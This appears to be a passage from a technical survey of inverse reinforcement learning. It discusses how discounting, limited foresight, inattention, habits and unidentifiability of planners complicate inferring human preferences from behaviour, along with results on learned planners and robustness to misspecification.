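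With this discounting, Alice leaves the paper until the last day if R is between 2 and 3. If R is above 3, she starts at once. If R is below 2, she never does it, although when R is just below 2 she keeps intending to do it later.

The same discounting can produce quite different behaviour, depending on how a person deals with her own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate (2025) distinguish three types of agent in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*. A naive agent, like Alice, plans each day as if she will stick to the plan. A resolute agent does stick to her first plan, so a resolute Alice would work on day two. A sophisticated agent foresees that she will change her mind and plans accordingly, so a sophisticated Alice would do the work within the first three days.

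Their example is a gym. Paying for membership is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person joins and exercises, a naive one joins but doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated one never joins. All three have the same reward function, but a learner that assumes consistent preferences would have to conclude that the naive person likes paying for memberships.

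### What the discounting leaves hidden

A learner that knows exactly how someone discounts may still be unable to work out what would be best for her. Skalse and Abate prove this, assuming unlimited data and known dynamics, for Boltzmann-noisy versions of all three types of discounter in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length. For any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting, unless the person gives the next step the same weight relative to the present as the exponential rule does. The theorem also covers people who plan a fixed number of steps ahead and ignore everything later.

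Different rewards can explain the same choice. For example, Alice has one chance to do a task, and the rate at which she turns it down shows that it is worth −0.25 to her. This fits an immediate reward of −1 followed by a reward of 1.5 the next day, which she discounts by half (−1 + 1.5/2 = −0.25). It fits an immediate reward of −0.25 with no later reward equally well. An assistant that discounts exponentially, with γ = 0.9, would value the task at 0.35 in the first case and −0.25 in the second, so Alice's choice doesn't determine whether the assistant should recommend the task.

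This ambiguity does not arise in the nine-day example, because the learner was given the cost of 1. But the theorem allows any reward for any state and action. The ambiguity is also harmless if the assistant only has to choose as Alice would in the same situation. If her delays are a mistake that she wants help with, however, the assistant has to discount differently from her.

A rush before a deadline doesn't prove that someone is biased, because a perfectly patient person can rush too. If she has the same reward of 2.5 and her cost of working varies at random between 0 and 2 from day to day, she waits for an easy day and becomes less choosy as the deadline approaches. If she hasn't finished yet, she works with probability 0.375 on day seven, 0.5 on day eight and 1 on day nine. She leaves the paper until the last day about 7% of the time.

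Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove a general version of this for people who apply one extra discount to everything later than today. If the net benefit of finishing varies at random in the same way every period, such people become more likely to finish as the deadline nears. But any such rising pattern is consistent with whatever discounting an analyst assumes, given a suitable distribution of benefits. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, likewise find that both explanations are possible. The second learner in Steinhardt and Evans's example does well partly because they built in the assumption that the work is equally burdensome every day.

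### Planning only a few steps ahead

People also fail to look far enough ahead. The parking driver earns 1 for every step in which she is parked. If she counts only the rewards of the current step and the next one, she tends to drive into the free space when she is beside it, because the reward falls within those two steps. When she is out in the street, neither driving nor waiting earns anything within two steps, so she chooses between them at random.

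A Boltzmann learner that assumes unlimited foresight can fit this behaviour perfectly. With β = 1, a reward of 0.1 for being parked, −0.9 for standing beside the space and 0 for the street gives the same probability for every action in every state. This reward implies that the driver dislikes being next to a free space nine times as much as she likes being parked. If the learner then drives for her, it will calculate that leaving the street gains nothing, when parking from there is really worth 8.1. No amount of further data from this street would expose the error, because the learner already predicts her actions correctly.

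In other cases the wrong reward predicts behavior only slightly less accurately than the right one, so small errors elsewhere in the model can hide the difference. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99% of the days. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but a minor mistake about how the task serves the goal could push its accuracy below 99%. A learner that picks the more accurate model would then pick the wrong reward.

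### Foresight that depends on the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds limited foresight into the demonstrator model. It starts from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy against a classifier as GAIL does, but also learns a reward. It trains several policies with a shared reward instead of a single policy. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. Another network, the router, weights the policies according to the current state.

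The method was tested on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in traffic situations it had not been trained on.

| Method | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth of foresight | 0.610 | 0.654 |
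| Several depths, fixed weights within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, weights depend on the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behavioural cloning, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

This is good evidence that limited, varying foresight describes people better than unlimited foresight does. It is much weaker evidence that the inferred reward is better, because behavioural cloning predicted best without inferring any reward, and on the highway a simple rule based on time to collision did equally well.

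Kim and colleagues fitted the router after they had finished training the reward and the policies, so moving from fixed to state-dependent weights changed only the predictions and can't have improved the reward either. The new method's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 on average for street crossing and 0.86 for the highway, which is about as well as two training runs of the same method agreed. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so we can't tell from the data which method came closer.

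It is also uncertain whether the inferred depth measures how far ahead people really look. On the highway, more impulsive people showed a larger change in depth near another car (a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their scores), but the size of each person's change was only weakly reproducible across training runs. For street crossing, the corresponding correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues propose testing this by putting people under time pressure, which should reduce the inferred depth if it measures foresight.

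### Failing to notice the ice

A driver may plan far enough ahead and still leave something out of the plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a person who chooses a few objects to attend to and then plans as if nothing else existed. She prefers sets of objects that are small and that lead to good plans. She may also have a bias, such as a habit of ignoring ice.

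In their grid world, the reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone and −100 for hitting a parked car. Ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 100 drives by a driver biased to ignore ice, then fitted a standard IRL model to those drives. The model included the true reward, and they estimated the amount of noise, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between cones.

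The fitted model was still noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver had crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, while the model used the first and largely avoided the second. This is probably because a bonus can lead a driver onto the ice but can't make her steer like someone who doesn't expect to slip. A reward with a separate number for every state and action could have matched how often the simulated driver took each action, but it would have been as useless on a new road as the reward, described earlier, that penalises everything the expert didn't do.

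Banerjee and colleagues then inferred the biases from behaviour. With 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered biases about ice and cones well, but a bias to ignore parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the model's driver usually attends to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias rarely shows in its driving. In a more realistic simulator with traffic recorded on real roads, about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to estimate three other biases. All of this assumed a known reward, whereas IRL would have to infer the reward and the bias together, from the behaviour of real people.

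### When a known mistake reveals more

A learner that knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more from them than from a perfect demonstrator. For example, a rational person starts the paper on the first day whether R is 1.5 or 150. Alice rushes at the last minute, so a learner that knows how she discounts can infer that R is between 2 and 3.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how a demonstrator's biases affect reward learning. They produced each bias by changing one part of the equation that defines the value of a state for an optimal agent. For example, changing the transition probabilities gives optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the discounting gives short-sightedness. They simulated people with each bias in small random environments and gave the learner the correct model of the bias. With enough data, every bias except a distorted perception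 of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the learner did better than it did with a perfectly rational person. At many other strengths, it did worse.

A driving test shows where the extra information comes from. A simulated driver merges into traffic, and the learner starts with four equally likely candidate rewards. If the driver plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the same two cars under all four, so the learner's typical probability for the true reward stays at 0.25. If she plans only three steps ahead, she merges when she cares little about speed but swerves off the road to overtake when she cares a lot, and the typical probability rises to 0.50.

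Chan and colleagues also prove that in some families of tasks, a learner can infer nothing about the reward from an optimal agent's policy but can identify it exactly from a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy. As the previous section explained, a learner that knows β can calculate the difference in value between two actions from how often the agent picks each one.

The benefit disappears if the learner gets the bias wrong. When the learner assumed Boltzmann noise but people had other biases, its conclusions were often worse than its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because she couldn't see the larger one farther away, and the learner inferred that the two rewards were worth nearly the same.

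A learner with only a rough model of the bias often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This was true of learners that knew the type of bias but not its strength, and of learners that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots. All of their demonstrators were simulated, each with a single bias that the researchers wrote as an equation. Real people have several biases at once, and discovering them from behaviour is a harder problem.

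### Habits

The Boltzmann model also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. A commuter who took the longer route on Monday is no more likely to take it on Tuesday than anyone else with the same preferences. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people are more consistent than this, whether because of biases, muscle memory or limited time to think. In their model a person makes one noisy choice among whole policies and then follows the chosen policy:

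P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The model still assigns higher probability to good policies than to bad ones. But a demonstrator who has settled on a slightly bad policy will keep repeating the same mistake, and the model learns to predict it.

A simple example is a commuter whose reward is 1 higher for route B than for route A. She has one of two habits, taking A nine days in ten or taking B nine days in ten. If the probability of each habit is proportional to the exponential of its average daily reward (β = 1), she has the A habit with probability 0.31. The probability that she takes A on the first day is 0.35. After she has taken A four days in a row, the probability that she takes it on the fifth is 0.90. The ordinary Boltzmann model, with the same rewards and β, gives a probability of 0.27 every day, regardless of her earlier choices.

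Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing the cooking game Overcooked. The models were given the game's reward and had to predict each player's next action from that player's earlier actions in the same game, which lasted less than three minutes. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a behavioural-cloning model trained on other people's games. Robots trained with the policy model as a partner also cooperated better with a simulated human than robots trained with the Boltzmann model.

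They leave reward inference to future work but expect the better predictions to improve it too. In Milli and Dragan's comparison of teachers and learners, however, the model that predicted people's actions better led to worse guesses about the reward.

A more direct reason to expect an improvement is that the learner draws weaker conclusions from repetition under the policy model. Suppose the learner doesn't know which route the commuter prefers, only that one is better by 1. Under the Boltzmann model, four mornings on route A raise the odds that she prefers A by a factor of 55, and every further morning multiplies the odds by another 2.7. Under the model with two habits, the factor is 2.2 after four mornings and never exceeds 2.23. The repeated mornings show which habit she has, but that habit is only one piece of evidence about her preference. To learn more, the learner has to watch her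 make different choices or watch other people who share her preference.

Watching other people helps only if they formed their habits independently. If a misleading road sign sends twenty commuters down route A, the model treats their habits as twenty separate pieces of evidence, and the odds favour the wrong preference by a factor of about 9 million.

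## Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from mistakes

A learner can correct for a person's mistakes if it has a model of which mistakes she makes. In most of the methods described so far, researchers chose the kind of mistake in advance and the learner estimated only its strength. Nobody has a complete list of human mistakes, so it would be better to infer a person's goals and mistakes together from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to do this, even if we knew what she would do in every possible situation.

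### Five explanations of the same behaviour

The first premise is that a person has a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, including any errors the person makes. The second premise is that the learner knows the environment and the person's complete policy. This makes the learner's task as easy as possible, since watching the person any longer would teach it nothing. It then has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy.

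Suppose a woman smokes at parties but not at home. Her friends would probably say that she wants to quit but gives in at parties. At least four other explanations predict the same behaviour. In each row below, any reward not mentioned is zero.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | Best policy under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit, gives in at parties | 1 for refraining | Picks the best action at home and the worst at parties | Never smoke |
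| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Smokes at parties and refrains at home, whatever the reward | Any |
| Greedy planner | 1 for smoking at parties and for refraining at home | Picks the highest immediate reward | Smoke only at parties |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 for smoking at parties and for refraining at home | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Smoke only at home |
| First explanation with its signs flipped | −1 for refraining | Picks the worst action at home and the best at parties | Always smoke |

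An assistant trying to help her would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted. This example has only four possible policies, and each is best under at least one of these rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Anyone can build them for any policy without knowing anything else about the person. The indifferent planner outputs the person's policy whatever the reward is. In the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, so a planner that maximises immediate reward copies the person. The anti-greedy pair uses the negative of that reward, and its planner minimises it.

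Since the indifferent planner fits any reward, the person's behaviour rules out no reward. Watching a perfect expert under many different dynamics could narrow down the rewards, but this does not help with someone who may make mistakes, because the degenerate planner-reward pairs can also reproduce whatever that person does under those dynamics.

Armstrong and Mindermann use deterministic policies, but a construction similar to the greedy pair works for noisy ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward of log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability of each action, always fits perfectly. If a driver beside a free space drives in with probability 0.71 and waits with probability 0.29, the rewards are −0.34 and −1.24. Under the maximum-entropy model with β = 1, such rewards make the soft value of every state zero, so only the immediate reward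 affects her choice, and the model reproduces the original probabilities.

Economists also cannot tell from choices alone whether someone who always picks tea over coffee prefers tea or has never noticed the coffee. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) describes three models of imperfectly rational choice that an analyst cannot uniquely identify even with a person's choices from every possible menu.

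### How badly an assistant could do

Suppose an assistant will make one choice for the woman at a party and one at home, and each action can be worth anything from −1 to 1. It can lose at most 2 per choice, or 4 in total, by taking actions worth −1 when the alternatives were worth 1. If it knows nothing about her reward, every policy it could follow loses at least 2 under some possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result, that every policy has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward, from a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others.

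This follows from comparing any reward with its negative. The best policy under one is the worst under the other, so the assistant's losses under the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. For the most extreme rewards here, the gap is 4, so at least one of the losses is 2 or more. An assistant that flips a coin for each choice never has an expected loss above 2, and no policy can guarantee less.

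This is a worst case, and an assistant with sensible beliefs about planners could do much better on average. But it needs those beliefs before it can learn anything from behaviour. The likelihood of a policy, given a reward R, is a sum over all planners p:

P(policy | R) = Σₚ P(policy | R, p) × P(p)

The sum cannot be computed without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

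### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. They then argue as follows:

1. Given any planner and reward that fit, one can get the policy by running the planner on the reward. This takes only a few extra instructions, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
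2. Given the policy, one can build each degenerate pair with a few extra instructions, so these pairs are hardly more complex than the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

This holds even if the woman really wants to quit and the shortest program for her policy simulates both that wish and her lapses. The indifferent planner can contain that entire program and still be paired with a reward of zero.

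The sign-flipped pair of planner and reward differs from the original by only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one where the planner takes the reward as input. The signs cancel, so the demonstrator's behaviour stays the same. Flipping both signs again restores the original pair, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other.

Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the original explanation is 1,024 times as likely as the flipped version. But this advantage depends on the programming language. In a language where finding the lowest number takes less code than finding the highest, the flipped version could have the shorter program.

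An odd enough language could even make the right explanation the simplest. The single digit 0 could stand for "wants to quit, gives in at parties", while every other pair needed an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which the conversions described above add at most c bits. Their proof applies to such languages, but there is only an argument that ordinary languages meet the requirement with a small c. The argument is plausible because a short loop is enough to find the action with the highest reward.

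NeurIPS 2018 accepted the paper and published the reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer objected that this kind of constant could be large. The number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the constant, so being one of them might mean little. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and considered it the paper's main new contribution because Everitt and others had already proved the regret result.

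Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to contain much detail about human biases. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is irrational, and individuals change their minds about it, so choosing one of these judgements adds information that is not in the behaviour.

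If the conjecture is wrong, the right explanation may be about as simple as the degenerate ones. A learner that favours simple explanations would still not single it out, but would give it substantial probability.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would rule out all three degenerate pairs, but not a pair whose planner is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

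### Christiano's argument about doing better than people

Christiano had made a related argument in 2015, without theorems. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He considers even this problem far from solved.

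A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, a system needs a model of her errors that identifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

A woman watches another episode seven nights out of ten, although going to bed would be better for her. A Boltzmann learner treats the three nights when she goes to bed as mistakes, and an assistant that relied on it would keep her up every night. A learner with a model of temptation could treat the other seven nights as mistakes instead. Both learners can predict her behaviour equally well, so comparing their predictions would not show which one an assistant should rely on.

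Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing all of human behaviour. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

He also suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question is not well defined. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's first premise. On this theory, preferences result from a continuing process in which people form themselves under the influence of others, rather than existing before social life and causing behaviour. The planner-and-reward model can handle one of the paper's examples, a person who prefers rock music at one time and electronic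 music later, by including the person's history in the state. The claim about causes is a more serious problem, because if it is right, there is no true reward to find. Even then, an assistant would have to decide whether to offer the smoker a cigarette.

### Learning the planner from examples

Many theorems in machine learning show that learning is impossible without assumptions, but they often matter little in practice because weak assumptions are enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether weak assumptions are also enough for learning planners.

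One method represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. The network's structure resembles value iteration, a standard way of calculating how good each state is. Once the network has learned how someone plans, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That is not enough, because someone who seeks a reward and someone who avoids its negative behave identically in all of them. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

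- The learner knows the person's reward in some tasks. It trains the planner on those and then infers the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulated demonstrators included an unbiased one and five biased ones: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one who looked only a few steps ahead, one who overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and one who underestimated it. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The first method used 7,000 policies with known rewards to infer the rewards behind another 1,000.

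Each score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn if it planned using the inferred reward. The first two columns show averages across the six demonstrators.

| Learner | Without noise | With noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
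| Learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Uses exact value iteration, learns no planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best overall scores, but mostly because it worked for demonstrators both with and without noise. For demonstrators without noise, it did no better on average than assuming they were optimal. The clearest gain on a systematic bias was for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning the planner with known rewards scored over 98, while assuming Boltzmann demonstrators scored about 76. Starting with a near-optimal planner instead of known rewards gave no clear gain for these demonstrators.

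Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is small compared with what the neural network loses by planning only approximately. For an unbiased demonstrator without noise, exact value iteration scored 98.1, while the two learned planners scored between 86 and 89. The comparison is less one-sided across all the demonstrators, because exact value iteration did badly with most of them when they were noisy. Without noise, it also scored best on average for biased demonstrators, although it did not model their biases.

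The drop to 2.6 without the near-optimal start is expected given the sign flip. The learner had thousands of policies but no information about whether the demonstrators sought or avoided rewards. The near-optimal start supplies that information, but a person's behaviour cannot confirm it because the flipped planner fits equally well. Shah and colleagues also call their shared assumption that people plan the same way across tasks a strong one. A person may use different rules of thumb for cooking and for investing.

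### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour with known rewards. The network predicts the reward of any given state directly from the behaviour, without a model of how the demonstrator plans.

Suppose people in the training examples pointed at the object they wanted eight times in ten and at the one next to it the other two times. If the wanted object is worth 1 and the other 0, the network learns to predict 0.8 for the object someone points at and 0.2 for its neighbour, so fetching the object pointed at is the best choice on average. If people had instead pointed at objects they wanted taken away, the network would have learned the opposite from the same gestures. The gestures alone don't show whether people want an object or want it removed, so the network has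 to learn this from the known rewards in the training examples.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this method does as well as the observed behaviour allows. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, but nobody has to describe how people plan.

Tests of the method used a simulated robot arm. A policy scored 1 if it reached the goal and 0 if it ended no closer than it started. In one test the arm had to pick up an object and place it, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, against 0.90 for one trained on the true reward, while standard imitation methods scored 0 or less. The method also worked when the demonstrations showed the arm reaching for a mirror image of the goal, because each wrong position still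 corresponded to one right position.

These results needed many labels. The main experiments used 12.8 million, with 10,000 labelled states in each of 1,280 tasks. In a harder test, where the arm circled a wrong position, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the score from 0.93 to 0.50 for reaching and from 0.78 to 0.02 for picking and placing. When the labels missed states that the policy later explored, the inferred reward sometimes had loopholes.

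A version of the method also scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grids for every type of demonstrator, so their data contained enough information to infer the rewards well. The approximate planner was probably the main obstacle.

All these rewards came from simulators. With human demonstrators, someone has to decide what each person wanted in the training tasks. A researcher can pay participants for points in a game and label each point as a reward, but a participant may care more about finishing early. The method also relies on people revealing their goals in the same way in games as in decisions about careers or health.

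### Testing people instead of watching them

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states a general limit on learning from passive records. If two possible worlds would produce the same records of a person but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on those records must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the worlds, however long the records are. Reliable statements from the person, interventions or justified restrictions on which worlds are possible can distinguish the two.

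*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what interventions can reveal about a biased user. The user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, like someone playing several slot machines. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and her chance of picking an option equals the probability that it is the best, given what she thinks she has seen. An observer sees only her choices.

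Suppose she overlooks one win in five but never mistakes a loss for a win. Machines that pay out 50% and 25% of the time then look to her like machines that pay out 40% and 20% of the time. An unbiased user whose machines really did pay out at those lower rates would make each choice with the same probability as she does. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for this kind of fixed bias, an observer who sees only choices can do no better than guess. In their simulations, trained classifiers were right 50% of the time.

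An intervention can reveal a different bias, confirmation bias, in which a user notices every win but overlooks more losses the more she trusts a machine. If the observer secretly makes her favourite machine lose every time, an unbiased user soon tries another, while a biased user keeps playing. In one simulation, the observer could tell the two apart with an average error of about 5% after 16 rounds if it could also make the user stay at the machine, and after 27 rounds if it could not. Whether passive observation could eventually reveal this bias too is an open question.

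The same test cannot distinguish the user who overlooks one win in five from the unbiased user. She sees every loss correctly, so forced losses affect both users in the same way.

The test also relies on the user wanting to win and having either no bias or this particular one. Someone who likes a machine and doesn't mind losing would keep playing too. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits or changing goals could explain real people's choices. They also say that 16 forced failures in a row would be too disruptive in practice, and that real systems should never fabricate outcomes.

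Interventions can reveal behaviour that a learner has not yet seen, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. The complete policy in that result already includes how a person would react to forced losses and what she would say if asked what she wants. The smoker's statement "I want to quit" is strong evidence if she is honest and knows what she wants. But an indifferent planner can produce the same words, so the learner has to assume that she is reliable.

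### Assumptions that people share

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people infer each other's goals all the time, even from failures. Their program does something similar by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that human observers are subject to the same theorem, so when observers agree, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

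A learner can infer more from behaviour if it assumes more about how the demonstrator chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study demonstrators who improve over time. If a learner assumes only that these demonstrators' average loss eventually shrinks to zero, it can find the preferred action in each state but nothing general about the value of the other actions. Assuming Boltzmann-rational choice allows a guarantee on the whole reward function, but a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

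The process that produces the behaviour is another source of information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may be doing so because she wants the money and has calculated that she will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. In this situation the two rewards are exact negatives of each other.

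If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code to see whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The researcher would still have to trust that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. The variables in a human brain have no labels, so a researcher would first have to work out which activity represents a belief and which a desire.

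## How wrong the model of the demonstrator may be

A learner cannot tell from behaviour alone how a person turns preferences into actions, so it has to assume a model of the demonstrator. Any model simple enough to write down will be wrong about people in some way. Some of these errors are harmless, but others make the learner infer the wrong reward however much data it has.

A wrong β is usually harmless. Suppose the parking driver's β is 3 and the learner assumes it is 1. When she is beside the free space, driving in is worth 0.9 more to her than waiting, so she drives in with probability 0.94. Someone with a β of 1 would drive in that often only if the difference were 2.7. The learner therefore infers that being parked is worth 3 per step instead of 1. Tripling every reward does not change which action is best, so the error matters only if the learner compares the reward with something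 else, such as a penalty for delay.

A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a woman can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in two steps. Her discount factor is 0.6, so the later reward is worth 0.6² × 2 = 0.72 to her, and she takes the 1. A learner that assumes she is optimal with a discount factor of 0.95 infers that the later reward is at most 1/0.95² ≈ 1.11.

If the learner makes the same choice on her behalf and again uses a discount factor of 0.95, its two errors cancel out and it takes the reward of 1, as she would. But suppose the choice is between 1.15 now and the later reward after only one step. She would wait, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The learner values waiting at no more than 0.95 × 1.11 = 1.05, so it takes the 1.15.

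### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for which errors are harmless. Let g be the process that really turns a person's reward function into a policy, and let f be the learner's model of that process. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the person's true reward. The model f is robust to g if, for every pair of rewards,

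f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂

where ≡ means that the two rewards are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The definition has three further conditions:

- f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂, so the learner would succeed if its model were right;
- f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model;
- f and g are different, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate.

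Skalse and Abate use two standards for when two rewards are equivalent. The weaker requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stronger also requires them to rank all other policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is not available.

For example, a commuter has three routes home. The quickest has the highest reward, and the other two have rewards that are lower by 1 and by 10. She takes the quickest route 90% of the time, but when she isn't paying attention she picks one of the others at random, so she takes each of them 5% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that both are worse than the quickest by log(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89. It finds the optimal policy but wrongly ranks the other two routes as equal. If roadworks close the quickest route, the inferred rewards give no reason to avoid the worst one.

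Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first is potential shaping, and the second is multiplying by a positive number. The third is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, which is possible when the reward depends on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. On an icy road, for example, this could mean raising the reward for sliding sideways and lowering the reward for going straight.

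### Which errors the standard models tolerate

The table shows what Skalse and Abate prove about the standard models. "Yes" means that, with unlimited data, the learned reward is certain to be equivalent to the true one.

| Learner's model | Error in the model | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Wrong β | Yes | Yes |
| Boltzmann | Any other error, if the best action is still the most common one in every state | Yes | No |
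| Boltzmann | The best action is not always the most common one | No | No |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong weight on randomness | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Any other error | Only in some cases | No |
| Optimal | Any error | No | No |
| Any of the three | Wrong discount factor or dynamics | No | No |

A Boltzmann learner always infers that the most common action in a state is the best one. This inference is correct for the commuter and for someone who is more reliable in some states than in others. It is wrong for the woman who watches another episode seven nights out of ten, but it would have been correct if she had done so only four nights.

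The optimality model tolerates no errors, because a single mistake makes a bad action look as good as the best one. In a later paper that combines their results, Skalse and Abate give a more general reason. A Boltzmann policy contains details that don't affect which policy is optimal, such as exactly how often the person makes each mistake, and the model can be wrong about those without harm, whereas a list of the optimal actions in each state contains no such details. They also prove that if the data would not let a learner with the right model identify the reward up to equivalence, no learner with a wrong model is guaranteed to identify it either.

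A person who follows the maximum causal entropy model, which uses soft values, may take a worse action most of the time. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational can then infer the opposite of the true preference, as in the example of the diner at the crossroads.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

The results for wrong discount factors and dynamics require the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. In 2023 Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would probably give a nearly correct reward. To check this, they needed a way to measure how different two rewards are.

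The ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards doesn't work. A reward and its double can be far apart although they rank every policy in the same order, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together although their rankings are opposite. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore standardise each reward before comparing them:

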